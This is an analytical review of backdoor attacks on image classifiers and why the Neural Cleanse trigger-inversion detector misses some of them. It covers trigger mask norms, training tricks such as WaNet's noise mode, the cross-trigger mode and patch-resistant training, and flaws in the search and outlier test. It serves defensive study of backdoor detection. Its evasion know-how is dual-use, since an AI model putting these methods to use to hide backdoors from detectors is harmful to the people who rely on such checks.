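The attacks tested in *BaDExpert* (2023), a paper about detecting triggered inputs, include one that blends a 32 × 32 picture of Hello Kitty into the image at 20% opacity. On a 32 × 32 image, the mask norm of this trigger is about 205.

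| Trigger on a 32 × 32 image | Share of pixels covered | Opacity | Mask norm | Change to a pixel of brightness 0.4, in steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, 4 × 4 | 1.6% | 100% | 16 | 153 |
| Fixed noise | 100% | 6.3% | 64 | 6 to 10 |
| White square, 14 × 14 | 19% | 100% | 196 | 153 |
| Hello Kitty blend | 100% | 20% | 205 | up to 31 |
| Mid-grey tint | 100% | 30% | 307 | 8 |

The tint and the noise change this pixel by about the same amount, but the tint's norm is almost five times as large. The smallest norm in the table belongs to an obvious white square. An invisible trigger can therefore have a large or small norm, and we cannot tell from its invisibility whether Neural Cleanse will catch it.

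These are the norms of the attacker's triggers, so they only set an upper limit on the size of the smallest working mask. In the 2019 tests, the recovered masks were smaller than the true ones, sometimes several times smaller. A model trained on a tint might also respond when the tint covers only half of the image, which would reduce the norm from 307 to about 154. The arithmetic shows only that a tint does not have to produce an outlier, and whether it does depends on what the model has learned.

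### Invisible triggers that Neural Cleanse caught

The noise example suggests that Neural Cleanse should be able to detect some invisible triggers if they are the same in every image. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) tested several such triggers in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*. (Shaofeng Li, the first author, is not the Li who led the work on ISSBA.) They write in their abstract that the attacks "effectively thwart" Neural Cleanse, but their results are much more mixed.

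Three of their triggers are fixed noise that they add to the image. They start from random noise and adjust it so that it strongly excites a chosen neuron near the network's output, while a penalty keeps the noise small. The three versions differ in how they measure "small":

- The L2 trigger limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes.
- The L0 trigger limits how many pixels change.
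- The L∞ trigger limits the largest single change.

They then retrain the network on images that carry the noise.

They tested with the traffic signs and type of network from Neural Cleanse's public code, and they rewrote the detection method for different software. The target label was 28, and the triggers worked on images of every class.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Labels that Neural Cleanse flagged |
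|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 square (original software) | 98.5% | 28, 12, 2 |
| L2 noise, limit 1 | 91.9% | 28 |
| L0 noise, limit 16 | 95.6% | 28, 0 |
| L∞ noise, limit 0.1 | 98.6% | 28, 11 |

Neural Cleanse flagged the target label every time. It was most precise with the L2 noise, where it flagged no other label. With the visible square, it also flagged two clean labels. Li and colleagues accept this result and explain it much as Wang and colleagues would, by saying that the backdoor makes the path to the target label far shorter than the path to any other.

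The size of the noise partly explains why. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the L2 noise is spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values, each value changes by about 0.018. By the same calculation as before, that gives a mask norm of about 37 on a mid-grey image. The L0 trigger changes at most 16 pixels, so its norm is at most about 16. Both are far below 196. But if the L∞ noise reaches its limit of 0.1 at every pixel, the mask value is 0.2 and the norm is about 205, slightly more than that of the largest square Neural Cleanse detected on traffic signs. Neural Cleanse still detected this noise, presumably because a smaller mask was enough to activate the backdoor.

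Neural Cleanse did miss the target label when Li and colleagues restricted the backdoor to a single pair of classes, so that the trigger sent images of class 4 to class 7 and was not meant to work on other classes. They tested the same three kinds of noise and a fourth trigger, the word "Apple" repeated 120 times, which they hid by overwriting the lowest bits of the image's colour values with the bits of the text. The text has 4,800 bits and a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 colour values, so some values have their two lowest bits overwritten, which changes them by at most 3 steps out of 255. All four attacks succeeded on more than 93% of the class 4 images. Neural Cleanse flagged labels 0 and 1 each time, and label 2 in three of the four cases, but never label 7.

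The ordinary search looks for one patch that works on every class, and it missed these backdoors because the attacker had no longer trained the model to respond to such a patch. Invisibility does not explain the misses, since the L0 trigger also escaped, although it changes no more pixels than the 4 × 4 square covers. Wang and colleagues had already proposed a separate search for each pair of classes to handle such backdoors, but with 43 labels this takes 1,806 searches instead of 43. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer method could reduce the computation but leave the details to future work.

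In a third test, Li and colleagues planted a separate backdoor for each of the 43 labels. The highest anomaly index was 1.37 with the hidden text, 1.80 with the L2 noise, 1.22 with the L0 noise and 1.57 with the L∞ noise, so Neural Cleanse flagged nothing. With every label infected, no clean majority remains for the outlier test to compare against, and visible squares would have the same effect. (The average accuracies and success rates reported here for the L0 and L∞ noise match those of the first test, with noise that worked on every class, to all four digits, which looks like a copying error. The anomaly indices are new.)

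Li and colleagues also argue that Neural Cleanse fails to recover the true trigger when the noise is scattered across the image, since the recovered patches look quite different from it. This is a problem for a defender who wants to use the recovered trigger to repair the model, but it doesn't matter for detection. In 2019, Neural Cleanse had already detected the two Trojan models even though the triggers it recovered looked different from the true ones.

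These experiments are evidence against the idea that invisible noise is enough to hide a static trigger that works on all classes from Neural Cleanse. They do not include one useful combination, hidden text as a trigger that works on all classes. The text is the same each time, but how it changes a colour value depends on the bits it replaces, so this trigger is not exactly a mask and a pattern.

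### Clean labels that small patches can reach

The mask norm can also cause false alarms, when a small patch works for a label that nobody has attacked. In Wang and colleagues' infected YouTube Face model, Neural Cleanse flagged the target label and 23 clean ones. In the Trojan Square model, it flagged one clean label. The faster version of the search reduced the false alarms on YouTube Face from 23 to 9.

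Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a serious problem. They argue that the flagged labels really are easier to reach than the others, and that a user may want to know this. They also retrained the models to ignore the patches found for these labels, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to make a model more robust, but it is less helpful for identifying the label an attacker has targeted, since 23 of the 24 flagged labels had not been targeted.

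In Li and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, the false alarms repeatedly involved labels 0, 1 and 2, across different triggers and target labels. Small patches probably reach these classes easily whatever the attacker does. In the models with a single infected pair, a defender would therefore have correctly rejected a backdoored model, but because of the wrong labels.

A few easily reached labels cause false alarms, but if small patches can reach every label, the method misses the backdoor because even a small trigger no longer stands out. This may happen with CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that Nguyen and Tran used to test WaNet. They built eight classes from three yes-or-no attributes: heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile. All eight classes contain the same kind of picture and differ mostly in a small part of the face. In their appendix, they leave out the patterns that Neural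 Cleanse found on CelebA. They explain that the subtle differences between faces make the patterns "too sparse and small" for people to analyse, for both clean and backdoored models.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the search on a clean model for the label "airplane" produced a pattern shaped like an airplane and large enough to overwrite the content of any image. A few scattered pixels that activate a backdoor are easy to notice next to patches that large. On CelebA, they might look like the patches for clean labels. WaNet's success in passing Neural Cleanse on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that warping defeats the search, since a small white square might have passed as well. Nguyen and Tran don't report the mask norms, so this remains a guess.

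### How well this fits each trigger

Filters fit the second explanation best. They cover the whole image, so even a moderate opacity gives a large mask norm, and the first explanation doesn't apply to a plain tint. Both explanations apply to a black-and-white filter, since the blends closest to it also have very large masks. Removing 80% of the colour by mixing in grey requires a mask value of 0.8 everywhere, which gives a norm of 819 on a 32 × 32 image.

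On traffic signs, a tint has a smaller mask norm than the 14 × 14 square only if its opacity is below about 19%. An experiment could test whether the mask norm is what hides tints. If it is, Neural Cleanse should catch faint tints more often than strong ones, even though people would find the faint ones harder to see, as long as the model has learned both equally well.

This explanation is less useful for warps. A warp has no mask norm, so its size cannot explain why inversion misses it. If the smallest patch for the target label is as large as those for clean labels, the reason must be how the attacker trained the model.

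ISSBA's hidden noise is too small for its size to be an obvious obstacle. It typically changed ImageNet pixel values by about 11 steps out of 255, which corresponds to a mask value of roughly 0.09 on mid-grey pixels. If the noise were the same for every image, its mask would have about 9% of the norm of a fully opaque mask, half the smallest limit that Wang and colleagues found. They didn't test ImageNet, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that variation from image to image protects this trigger, rather than size.

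Input-aware triggers fit this explanation worst. Nguyen and Tran don't report the density of their masks, but trojanvision's *dynamic*, the documentation for a software library's version of the attack, gives 0.032, the same value as BackdoorBench. This is a threshold in the penalty that keeps the masks small during training, so the density of the finished masks may differ somewhat. If they do have a density of 0.032, their norm is about one sixth that of the largest square that Neural Cleanse detected on traffic signs.

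A single mask that had to contain the patches of many different images could still be large. But the size of the individual patches cannot explain why the backdoor goes undetected. Nguyen and Tran also trained a CIFAR-10 model without requiring it to ignore triggers made for other images. They freeze the mask generator before this training, so the masks were presumably as small as before, yet Neural Cleanse easily detected the backdoor, with an anomaly index of 9.43.

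## Third explanation: the attacker's training removes small patches that would work

Neural Cleanse missed the input-aware models that Nguyen and Tran trained with one extra requirement, but easily caught the model they trained without it. The third explanation is that such differences in training decide whether trigger inversion works. Neural Cleanse examines only the finished network, so it can find only what the network learned to react to, which may not be the change the attacker applied.

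The two can differ because training rewards the right label, however the model reaches it. Wu and colleagues found that backdoored models often respond to triggers that were not in their training data, a behavior the researchers call trigger generalization. In one test, a model trained on images with a picture blended in at 10% strength also responded to the picture at 20% and 30%. A model trained at 30% did not respond easily to the fainter versions.

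If a small fixed patch also activates the backdoor, a small mask will work for the target label even when the attacker's own trigger is a warp. An attacker can try to prevent this by training the network to ignore any trigger except the intended one. If that succeeds, the smallest mask for the target label is about as large as those for clean labels, so the outlier test does not flag it.

### WaNet with and without the noise mode

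The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Nguyen and Tran trained WaNet models in two ways. The first used the usual mix of clean images and warped images labelled with the target class. These models classified clean images well and reliably gave warped ones the target label, but Neural Cleanse detected them. For the target label "airplane" on CIFAR-10, its search returned a few scattered points, a far smaller pattern than the airplane shape it found for a clean model. Nguyen and Tran conclude that the network had memorised pixel-level artefacts of the warp instead of learning the warp itself.

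The second way adds the noise mode, in which some training images get a different, random warp and keep their correct labels. For each clean image x with label y, the training procedure picks one of three options at random:

$$
(x,y)\mapsto
\begin{cases}
(x,\;y) & \text{with probability } 0.7\\
(\mathcal{W}(x,\,M),\;\text{target label}) & \text{with probability } 0.1\\
(\mathcal{W}(x,\,M+\text{rand}_{[-1,1]}(h,w,2)),\;y) & \text{with probability } 0.2
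\end{cases}
$$

Here W(x, M) is the image x after the fixed warp M, and h and w are the image's height and width. About 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images get the fixed warp and the target label, and about 10,000 get a random warp and keep their original labels.

The random warp is the attacker's warp plus a separate random displacement for every pixel. Nguyen and Tran call these displacements Gaussian noise, although their formula keeps them between −1 and 1. If they are drawn evenly from that range, their average size is 0.5, the same as for the displacements at M's control points.

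Nguyen and Tran don't specify which artefacts the first models had used, but the in-between values that the warp leaves next to sharp edges are a likely candidate. In the earlier example, a shift of half a pixel turned the row 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 0.5, 1, 1. Under the usual recipe, every training image with traces of warping has the target label, so the network needs to detect only a few of these traces. In the noise mode, the displacement at the second pixel might be 0.5 + 0.3, which gives the value 0.8, or 0.5 − 0.4, which gives 0.1. The image keeps its correct label in both cases. Two thirds of the warped training images are now made this way.

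A few odd pixels therefore no longer predict the target label. The network does better by checking whether many pixels have moved according to M, so a patch that imitates this evidence also needs many pixels. This would explain why the recovered patterns grow.

The finished models gave the following results, in percent:

| Dataset | Clean images, correct label | Fixed warp, target label | Random warp, correct label |
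|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 |
| Traffic signs | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 |
| CelebA | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 |

On CIFAR-10, the network clearly distinguishes the fixed warp from a random one. The fixed warp almost always produces the target label, while a random warp lowers accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

It might do so partly by treating roughness in the image as a sign that the trigger is absent, which is easier than what Nguyen and Tran intended. M is smooth, so neighbouring pixels move together, whereas the added displacements move each pixel separately and leave the image slightly rough. If the test images came from the same formula as the training images, the last column doesn't prove that the network would ignore a different smooth warp.

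With the noise mode, the models passed Neural Cleanse on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the pattern for the target label looked like the one from the clean model. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the anomaly index was lower than for clean models. Clean labels also differ somewhat in mask size, and an index below 2 may reflect little more than that, so the lower index isn't evidence that the backdoor made the target label unusually hard to reach.

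Nguyen and Tran repeated the comparison on MNIST and the traffic signs, and with a second target label on all three datasets. Each time, the patterns were small and sparse when the model was trained without the noise mode, and adding it made them fuller. The patterns on CelebA couldn't be interpreted because they were too sparse even for clean models.

This is hard to reconcile with the first explanation alone. A mask and a pattern cannot reproduce WaNet's warp, however the attacker trains the network. If that were the only reason for the misses, Neural Cleanse should have missed both kinds of model. But it caught one kind and missed the other, although the trigger formula, datasets and search were the same.

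A supporter of the first explanation could reply that a mask and a pattern can describe what the first network learned, a few oddly coloured pixels, but not what the second one learned. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it gives up the original claim, which was about the attacker's formula and not the learned rule. The reply also shows that the noise mode relies on the limits of the search. Training a network to respond only to one exact warp hides the backdoor from a search over patches, but wouldn't obviously hide it from a search over warps.

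A test with photographs gives some further evidence that the noise mode made the network learn the shape of the warp. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model labelled 98% of the clean photographs correctly and gave the target label to 96% of the warped ones. Displaying and photographing an image changes practically every pixel value, so a backdoor that relied on exact values in a few places should have worked less often. Nguyen and Tran report the test only for the finished attack, though, and not for a model trained without the noise mode, which would have been a useful comparison.

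### A trigger that must not work on other images

Nguyen and Tran had already used a similar step in the input-aware attack, a few months before WaNet. In its training, a tenth of the images get their own trigger and the target label. Another tenth get a trigger made for a different, randomly chosen image and keep their correct label, which Nguyen and Tran call the cross-trigger mode. The rest stay clean. The training loss also contains a diversity term,

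$$\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert}$$

where g(x) is the trigger generated for image x. The term is large when two different images get nearly the same trigger, so training pushes the triggers apart.

The resulting models passed Neural Cleanse on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. To find out which part of the training mattered, Nguyen and Tran removed the two additions in turn on CIFAR-10:

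| Cross-trigger mode | Diversity term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Passes Neural Cleanse; 88.2% of images with a borrowed trigger keep their correct label |
| No | Yes | Caught, with an anomaly index of 9.43; about 10% keep their correct label |
| Yes | No | Training fails, and all accuracies stay at 10% |
| No | No | Every image gets the same pattern, and the model behaves like an ordinary BadNets model |

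In the third row, the generator produces one pattern for all images, so the attacker trains the network to give the same input both the target label and the correct label, which no network can do.

The second row is the most informative. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a model that always predicts the target label is right about 10% of the time. An accuracy of about 10% on images with borrowed triggers therefore means that a trigger made for one image worked on nearly all the others. The diversity term was still in place, so the triggers presumably still differed from image to image, but the network's output did not depend on which one was used.

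The inequality behind Neural Cleanse predicts this result. If one generated trigger works on nearly every image, it is a static trigger, and the norm of its small mask is an upper bound on the norm of the smallest mask for the target label. The cross-trigger mode removes that bound because no generated trigger works on most images any more. To hide the backdoor, the attacker therefore has to both vary the trigger and train the network to reject triggers generated for other images.

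The cross-trigger mode counters Neural Cleanse more directly than WaNet's noise mode does. It trains the network to ignore thousands of borrowed triggers, each made of a mask and a pattern unrelated to the image underneath, and Neural Cleanse tries the same kind of trigger in its search. WaNet's noise images contain no patches, so any effect on patches comes indirectly, through the rule the network learns for warps.

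Neither method trains the network against every possible patch. The generator's triggers are a small sample of all masks and patterns, and a very different patch might still activate the backdoor. The large masks that Neural Cleanse returns show only that its search found no small patch that works, not that none exists.

Nguyen and Tran also increased the share of cross-trigger images from 2.5% to 50%, and accuracy on images with borrowed triggers rose from 80% to 93%. They give no Neural Cleanse results for these models, so their paper doesn't show whether the anomaly index fell gradually over the same range, as the third explanation suggests it would.

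Both attacks also passed when the backdoor moved every image to the next class in the list, so that class 3 became class 4 and so on. These results provide little evidence about training. As with the backdoors restricted to a single pair of classes, no patch has to send all images to the same class, so Neural Cleanse could be expected to miss even a plain white square.

### Training with the detector in mind

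The two attacks above change both the trigger and the training. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov changed only the training. Their trigger is a small fixed pixel pattern, the kind Neural Cleanse was built to find. Their attacker tampers with the code that computes the training loss and never sees the data or the finished model.

They view Neural Cleanse as a search for the smallest adversarial patch. On this view, a defender who runs it measures how well the model resists patches. An attacker can therefore escape detection by making the model more resistant, as long as the backdoor survives. They made this resistance a training goal, alongside accuracy on clean images and success of the backdoor.

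A test on ImageNet, with "hen" as the target label, compared the mask norm across three models. In the ordinary backdoored model, Neural Cleanse clearly identified the small trigger. In the model trained to resist patches, the recovered mask was larger than the one from a model with no backdoor. The patch-resistant model's backdoor still worked on 99.94% of images, and its accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9 percentage points to 68.2%.

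The first explanation cannot account for this, since a mask and a pattern can describe a fixed pixel pattern. The second cannot either, because the trigger was small and Neural Cleanse found it in the ordinary model.

The result does not quite fit the third explanation, though. The attacker's own trigger is a small patch, and it still works on almost every image. Training cannot have removed it without destroying the backdoor. A perfect search would therefore have returned a mask no larger than the trigger, and the actual search returned a much larger one, so the optimiser must have missed a solution that was there. (The search used a single colour channel, which might rule out an exact copy of a coloured trigger, but the same restricted search had no trouble with the ordinary model.)

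The attacker's training most likely stopped rough approximations of the trigger from working. In the 2019 tests, the recovered patch was never an exact copy. Gradient descent starts far from the trigger and improves in small steps, which requires that partly correct patches already work a little. If the network responds only to a nearly exact copy, those steps don't lead to the trigger.

The other two attacks, WaNet and the input-aware attack, have no static trigger that must survive training, so their training may have removed every small patch that worked. It may also have left some that are hard for inversion to find. A large recovered mask is consistent with either possibility.

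### ISSBA, where the attacker does not control training

ISSBA is a harder test for the third explanation because its attacker only supplies data. Li and colleagues, who designed it, assume that the attacker cannot influence the training loss, the schedule or the type of network, and that the victim trains normally on the poisoned images. They criticise the input-aware attack for needing control of the training loss, which they think makes it much less of a threat in practice.

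(The line between data and training is less sharp for WaNet than it may seem. Wu and colleagues also class it as an attack that controls training, but the noise mode consists only of warped images with correct labels. An attacker could in principle place a fixed set of them in the victim's data. ISSBA has no counterpart to these images at all.)

If a shortcut always appears unless the attacker trains it away, Neural Cleanse should catch ISSBA models, as it does WaNet models trained without the noise mode. Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with its default settings on ResNet-18 networks, using a 200-class subset of ImageNet and a face dataset. They compared ISSBA with two other triggers, an opaque white square with a cross through it and the same square blended in at low opacity. ISSBA had a lower anomaly index than either on both datasets. The patterns recovered for the two squares resembled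 the real trigger in the bottom right corner, while those recovered for ISSBA looked meaningless.

Li and colleagues base their argument on this comparison, not on the usual threshold of 2. A backdoor with a lower index than a white square is harder to detect, but it may still be caught.

Results on a second type of network, VGG-16, were mixed. ISSBA again had the lowest anomaly index on ImageNet, but on the faces it had the highest of the three attacks. Li and colleagues still count this as resistance because the recovered pattern was meaningless. They require Neural Cleanse both to single out a label and to return something close to the true trigger. Detection does not require a close match to the trigger, as the two Trojan models of 2019 showed. By the anomaly index alone, ISSBA was easier to detect on these faces than a white square.

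The noise was also interchangeable between images for the faces, but mostly not on ImageNet. A backdoor that accepts almost any piece of noise resembles the input-aware model without the cross-trigger mode, and under the third explanation it should have a high index. The match is imperfect because Li and colleagues measured interchangeability on ResNet-18, where the face model's index was lower than that of either square.

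The ImageNet results are the main problem for this explanation. Nobody trained the ImageNet model to reject borrowed noise, but it mostly did, and its anomaly index was low with both networks. The attacker's training therefore cannot be the reason for either result.

The network may have taken a shortcut that no small patch can imitate. Li and colleagues put hidden noise into photographs from a different collection, and the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of them. (It worked equally well on images of pure random noise, but this is weaker evidence because a classifier has to give such an image some label and might have chosen the target label anyway.) Wu and colleagues found that an ISSBA model is likely to respond to many hidden strings other than the one used in training, provided they are the same length. So the network seems to detect some trace that the encoder leaves in any picture,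 whatever the hidden string.

This would be a shortcut much like WaNet's pixel artefacts. A few points in fixed places could imitate those artefacts, but the encoder's trace apparently has to fit the picture around it, since borrowed noise does not work on ImageNet. If so, the first explanation accounts for the miss when applied to what the network learned. But Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues studied different models, and neither group tested this directly.

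Alternatively, a small patch may exist for the ImageNet models, and the search may have failed to find it. The published test doesn't rule this out. The ImageNet images are 224 × 224 pixels, so the search has to set 50,176 mask values, 49 times as many as on CIFAR-10.

The third explanation still looks right in claiming that detection depends on what the network learned. Its other claim, that the attacker has to control training to make the network evade detection, holds for WaNet and the input-aware attack but cannot be true in general if ISSBA really escapes detection on ImageNet.

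### Who ran the tests

Nearly all of these results come from the people who designed the attacks, who had a reason to want Neural Cleanse to fail. This is mainly a problem for the claim that an attack passes Neural Cleanse, since a badly tuned search would produce the same result. Comparisons within one attack are less affected. Nguyen and Tran reported that Neural Cleanse caught their models when they left out a training step, and the search used the same settings with and without that step, though they did have an interest in showing that the step was needed.

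Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), who designed neither WaNet nor ISSBA, tested both attacks in *SoK*. Neural Cleanse flagged WaNet models built on ResNet and VGG, and ISSBA models built on ResNet, VGG and AlexNet, but it did not identify the target label.

Abad and colleagues' models differ a good deal from the ones above. They started from networks already trained on ImageNet, kept most of the layers fixed, and poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the images, compared with the 10% that the attacks' designers used. A network with fixed early layers cannot develop new detectors for fine pixel artefacts, so it may learn a different or weaker shortcut than the one Nguyen and Tran saw.

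It is also unclear what a flag on the wrong label means. A defender would rightly reject the model, but if the search had found a shortcut into the backdoor, the target label should have stood out, and it did not. Although the models are infected, the flags may be false alarms caused by clean labels that happened to get small masks.

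## Fourth explanation: the search and the outlier test are unreliable

The explanations so far mostly assume that Neural Cleanse would find a small patch if one existed and would flag it as unusually small. If the search gets stuck or the outlier test gives the wrong result, some misses are unrelated to warps or filters, and Neural Cleanse should miss ordinary patches too. It does miss them on models with very few labels and on some very deep networks.

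### Models with few labels

The outlier test cannot work on a model with two labels. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, prove this in a few lines. Call the two mask norms a and b, with a the smaller. Their median is (a + b)/2, so both norms lie (b − a)/2 away from it. The median of two equal distances is that same distance, which makes the anomaly index of either label

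$$\frac{(b-a)/2}{1.4826\cdot(b-a)/2}=\frac{1}{1.4826}\approx 0.67$$

When a model has only two labels, the anomaly index is 0.67 for any two different norms, because the norms cancel out of the formula. For example, norms of 5 and 500 give the same index as norms of 99 and 100. The index never reaches the threshold of 2, so the test passes every two-label model, backdoored or clean.

With three labels the index can exceed 2, but it depends heavily on the gap between the two clean norms. The middle norm is the median, and the median distance is the smaller of the gaps between it and the other two norms. Norms of 12, 90 and 110 give the first label an index of 78 / (1.4826 × 20), or about 2.6, and the test flags it. If the largest norm is 120, the index falls to about 1.8 and the test misses the same backdoor. A clean model with norms of 80, 90 and 93 scores about 2.2, so the test flags it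 incorrectly.

The search itself can still be useful on such models. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, used Neural Cleanse's algorithm to compute masks and patterns but replaced the outlier test with a statistic they assessed separately for each label. For each clean image, they computed a small trigger that changes its label, then measured the share of other images in the same class whose labels the trigger also changes. They called the average of these shares "expected transferability".

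In a clean model, a change tailored to one image rarely works on another. In a backdoored model, the search tends to find the attacker's trigger for both. Take two random images, and let B be the probability that each one's trigger works on the other and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, only one of the two triggers works on the other image, so the average share is

$$B+\tfrac12(1-B-N)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(B-N)$$

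It exceeds one half exactly when B is larger than N, so the threshold does not depend on the other labels or the image size.

With this threshold, Xiang and colleagues found every target label in 103 of 105 two-class models with patch backdoors and cleared 131 of 145 clean models. For these backdoors, the search had worked and only the outlier test was at fault. Within one dataset, the mask norms of target labels were generally separable from the rest, though the right cut-off changed with the size of the images.

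The WaNet, input-aware and ISSBA tests all used models with more than two labels (the fewest was eight, for CelebA), so the proof doesn't explain those misses.

### Plain patches in deep networks

Qiu and colleagues' other experiment is more worrying, because it used datasets with enough labels and triggers of the kind that Neural Cleanse assumes. They put a white square on CIFAR-10 images and a white triangle on traffic signs, each covering 3.5% of the image. On each dataset, they trained four large networks with 19, 101, 150 and 152 layers, once with the backdoor and once without. All the backdoors worked on more than 99% of images.

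Neural Cleanse classified both the clean and the backdoored versions correctly in only one of the eight cases, the 19-layer network (VGG19) on CIFAR-10. On the traffic signs, it flagged both versions of VGG19 and of the 101-layer ResNet101. In the other five cases, including ResNet101 on CIFAR-10, it flagged neither.

A patch covering 3.5% of a 32 × 32 image has a mask norm of about 36. Since the patch also meets the required success rate of 99%, a perfect search would have returned a norm of about 36 or less for the target label. But the patches that Qiu and colleagues recovered from the deeper networks looked more like objects of the target class than like the trigger. The researchers suggest that deep networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct.

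Depth may not be the cause, since the four networks also differ in design and eight pairs of models is a small sample. Qiu and colleagues also tested two other detection methods and judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three. Still, none of the first three explanations accounts for these misses, because the trigger was a small fixed patch and the attacker did nothing unusual in training.

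### How the search gets stuck

In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) blame the unreliable search on the way Neural Cleanse multiplies the mask by the pattern. The blend changes a pixel with original value x by m·(p − x), so the effect of adjusting the mask value m depends on the current pattern colour p, and the effect of adjusting p is proportional to m.

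Suppose a backdoor reacts to one white pixel, the image is mid-grey there, and the pattern is currently black. Raising the mask value would darken the pixel, which doesn't activate the backdoor and adds to the penalty, so the optimiser lowers the mask towards 0. But as the mask value falls, the pattern's colour affects the image less, which weakens the gradient that would turn the pattern white. The search can then stop with the mask near 0, even though a white pixel would have activated the backdoor. Tao and colleagues call such points local optima, and their plot of the loss along two random directions has several dips where the search could stop.

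Their replacement has no mask. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, it computes

$$x'=\text{clip}\big(x+\tfrac12(\tanh b_p+1)-\tfrac12(\tanh b_n+1)\big)$$

for each colour channel of each pixel. The number b_p controls how much the value rises and b_n how much it falls, and clipping keeps the result in range. A penalty built from similar tanh terms approximates the number of changed pixels.

The method uses two terms because tanh is flat at both ends. A pixel that needs no change can stay on the flat part of both curves, where small adjustments have little effect. A single tanh running from full darkening to full brightening would be steepest at zero change, so the optimiser would rarely leave a pixel unchanged. When Tao and colleagues tried a single tanh on CIFAR-10, the search changed all 1,024 pixels. With two terms it changed about 39, and the plotted loss slopes down a single valley.

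They made most of their comparisons on clean models, searching for a patch that turns one class into another. To turn airplanes into dogs on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse changed 725 pixels and succeeded on 66% of images, while their method changed 39 and succeeded on 83%. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, Neural Cleanse changed more than 25,000 of the 50,176 pixels and succeeded on 42% of new images on average. Their method changed between 432 and 822 pixels and succeeded on 62%.

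The pixel counts exaggerate the difference because Neural Cleanse doesn't minimise them. Most of its mask values in the airplane example were below 0.1. Seven hundred pixels with a mask value of 0.05 have a norm of 35, slightly less than that of 39 opaque pixels. On a clean model for house numbers, the average size was 55 for Neural Cleanse and 33 for the new method, each by its own measure. The higher success rates are better evidence that the old search stops before finding the best trigger.

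### A better search on the missed backdoors

The better optimiser made little difference to the detection of ordinary patches. Tao and colleagues put it into K-Arm, an existing scanner built on Neural Cleanse's search, and tested 300 models from TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection. Accuracy on polygon triggers was already close to 90% and rose by at most two percentage points.

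The gain was much larger for WaNet. Tao and colleagues downloaded the four models that Nguyen and Tran had published and computed the anomaly index with both searches:

| WaNet model | Neural Cleanse | Tao and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| Traffic signs | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| CelebA | 1.03 | 3.04 |

Neural Cleanse missed all four models, as Nguyen and Tran reported, and the new search caught them all. Tao and colleagues say it found a much smaller trigger for the target label, and that the models had picked up "low level features such as curly lines". If these models were trained with the noise mode, as in the published attack, that training did not remove every small change that works. It may only have made them harder to find, which weakens the third explanation considerably.

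The new search changes more than the optimiser, though. It shifts pixel values instead of blending them, can treat the three colour channels differently, and measures size by roughly counting pixels. Some of the gain could come from the new size measure, which would support the second explanation instead. Tao and colleagues also give no indices for clean models on these four datasets, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. This matters most for CIFAR-10, where the index of 2.25 is only just above the threshold.

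Tao and colleagues report similar results for two other attacks. One was the fixed L2 noise of Shaofeng Li and colleagues, which Neural Cleanse had detected on traffic signs. They rebuilt the attack on CIFAR-10 with somewhat larger noise than in the original. Neural Cleanse gave an index of 0.77, and their own search gave 2.28. Neural Cleanse therefore detected this kind of trigger in one study but not in the other, although the datasets and noise levels differed.

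The other was the patch-resistant training from *Blind Backdoors*. The new search gave an index of 3.04 on an MNIST model trained to resist Neural Cleanse's search, and 3.37 on one trained to resist the new search itself. These results support the earlier conclusion that Neural Cleanse's search fails on such models.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) suggests why such training is effective. It reports that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger, and that this makes the model vulnerable to gradient-based inversion. This fits the earlier suggestion that the training hides the trigger by stopping rough copies of it from working.

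Tao and colleagues' search uses a better optimiser, but it still applies one fixed change to every image, so it cannot reproduce a warp either. In the WaNet models, it found a small change that the networks happen to react to, which is enough to reject a model but reveals little about the attacker's trigger.

### What a single low index can show

Anyone can check a small patch by pasting it onto more images, but a large mask is harder to check because the search may have missed a smaller one.

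Wang and colleagues warn users of their code that they have seen several cases where a wrong configuration led to poor detection. The search settings that users can change include the learning rate, the number of iterations and the initial weight of the size penalty.

*DF-LoGiT* (2026), which introduces a backdoor attack on vision transformers (a newer type of image network), reports a run that looks like such a case. The search used 300 iterations and a penalty weight of 0.01 on 100 ImageNet labels. Even for the five most suspicious labels, the masks covered about 53% of the pixels, and the recovered triggers succeeded on at least 99.89% of images. Wang and colleagues' version raises the penalty once a trigger succeeds on about 99% of images, so it might have shrunk these masks considerably. If the weight stayed fixed, as the description suggests, this run is weak evidence of how small a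 working mask could be.

The index can also vary widely under the same settings. In the earlier example with ten labels, suppose the search gets stuck at a norm of 80 for the target label. The index is then about 1.8 and the model passes. If another starting point leads to a norm of 60, the index is about 3.7 and the test flags the model. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), on backdoors that become active when software compresses a model, attributes recovered triggers that don't resemble the real ones to the "instability of Neural Cleanse". Some of the anomaly indices it reports were ten times as extreme as the others.

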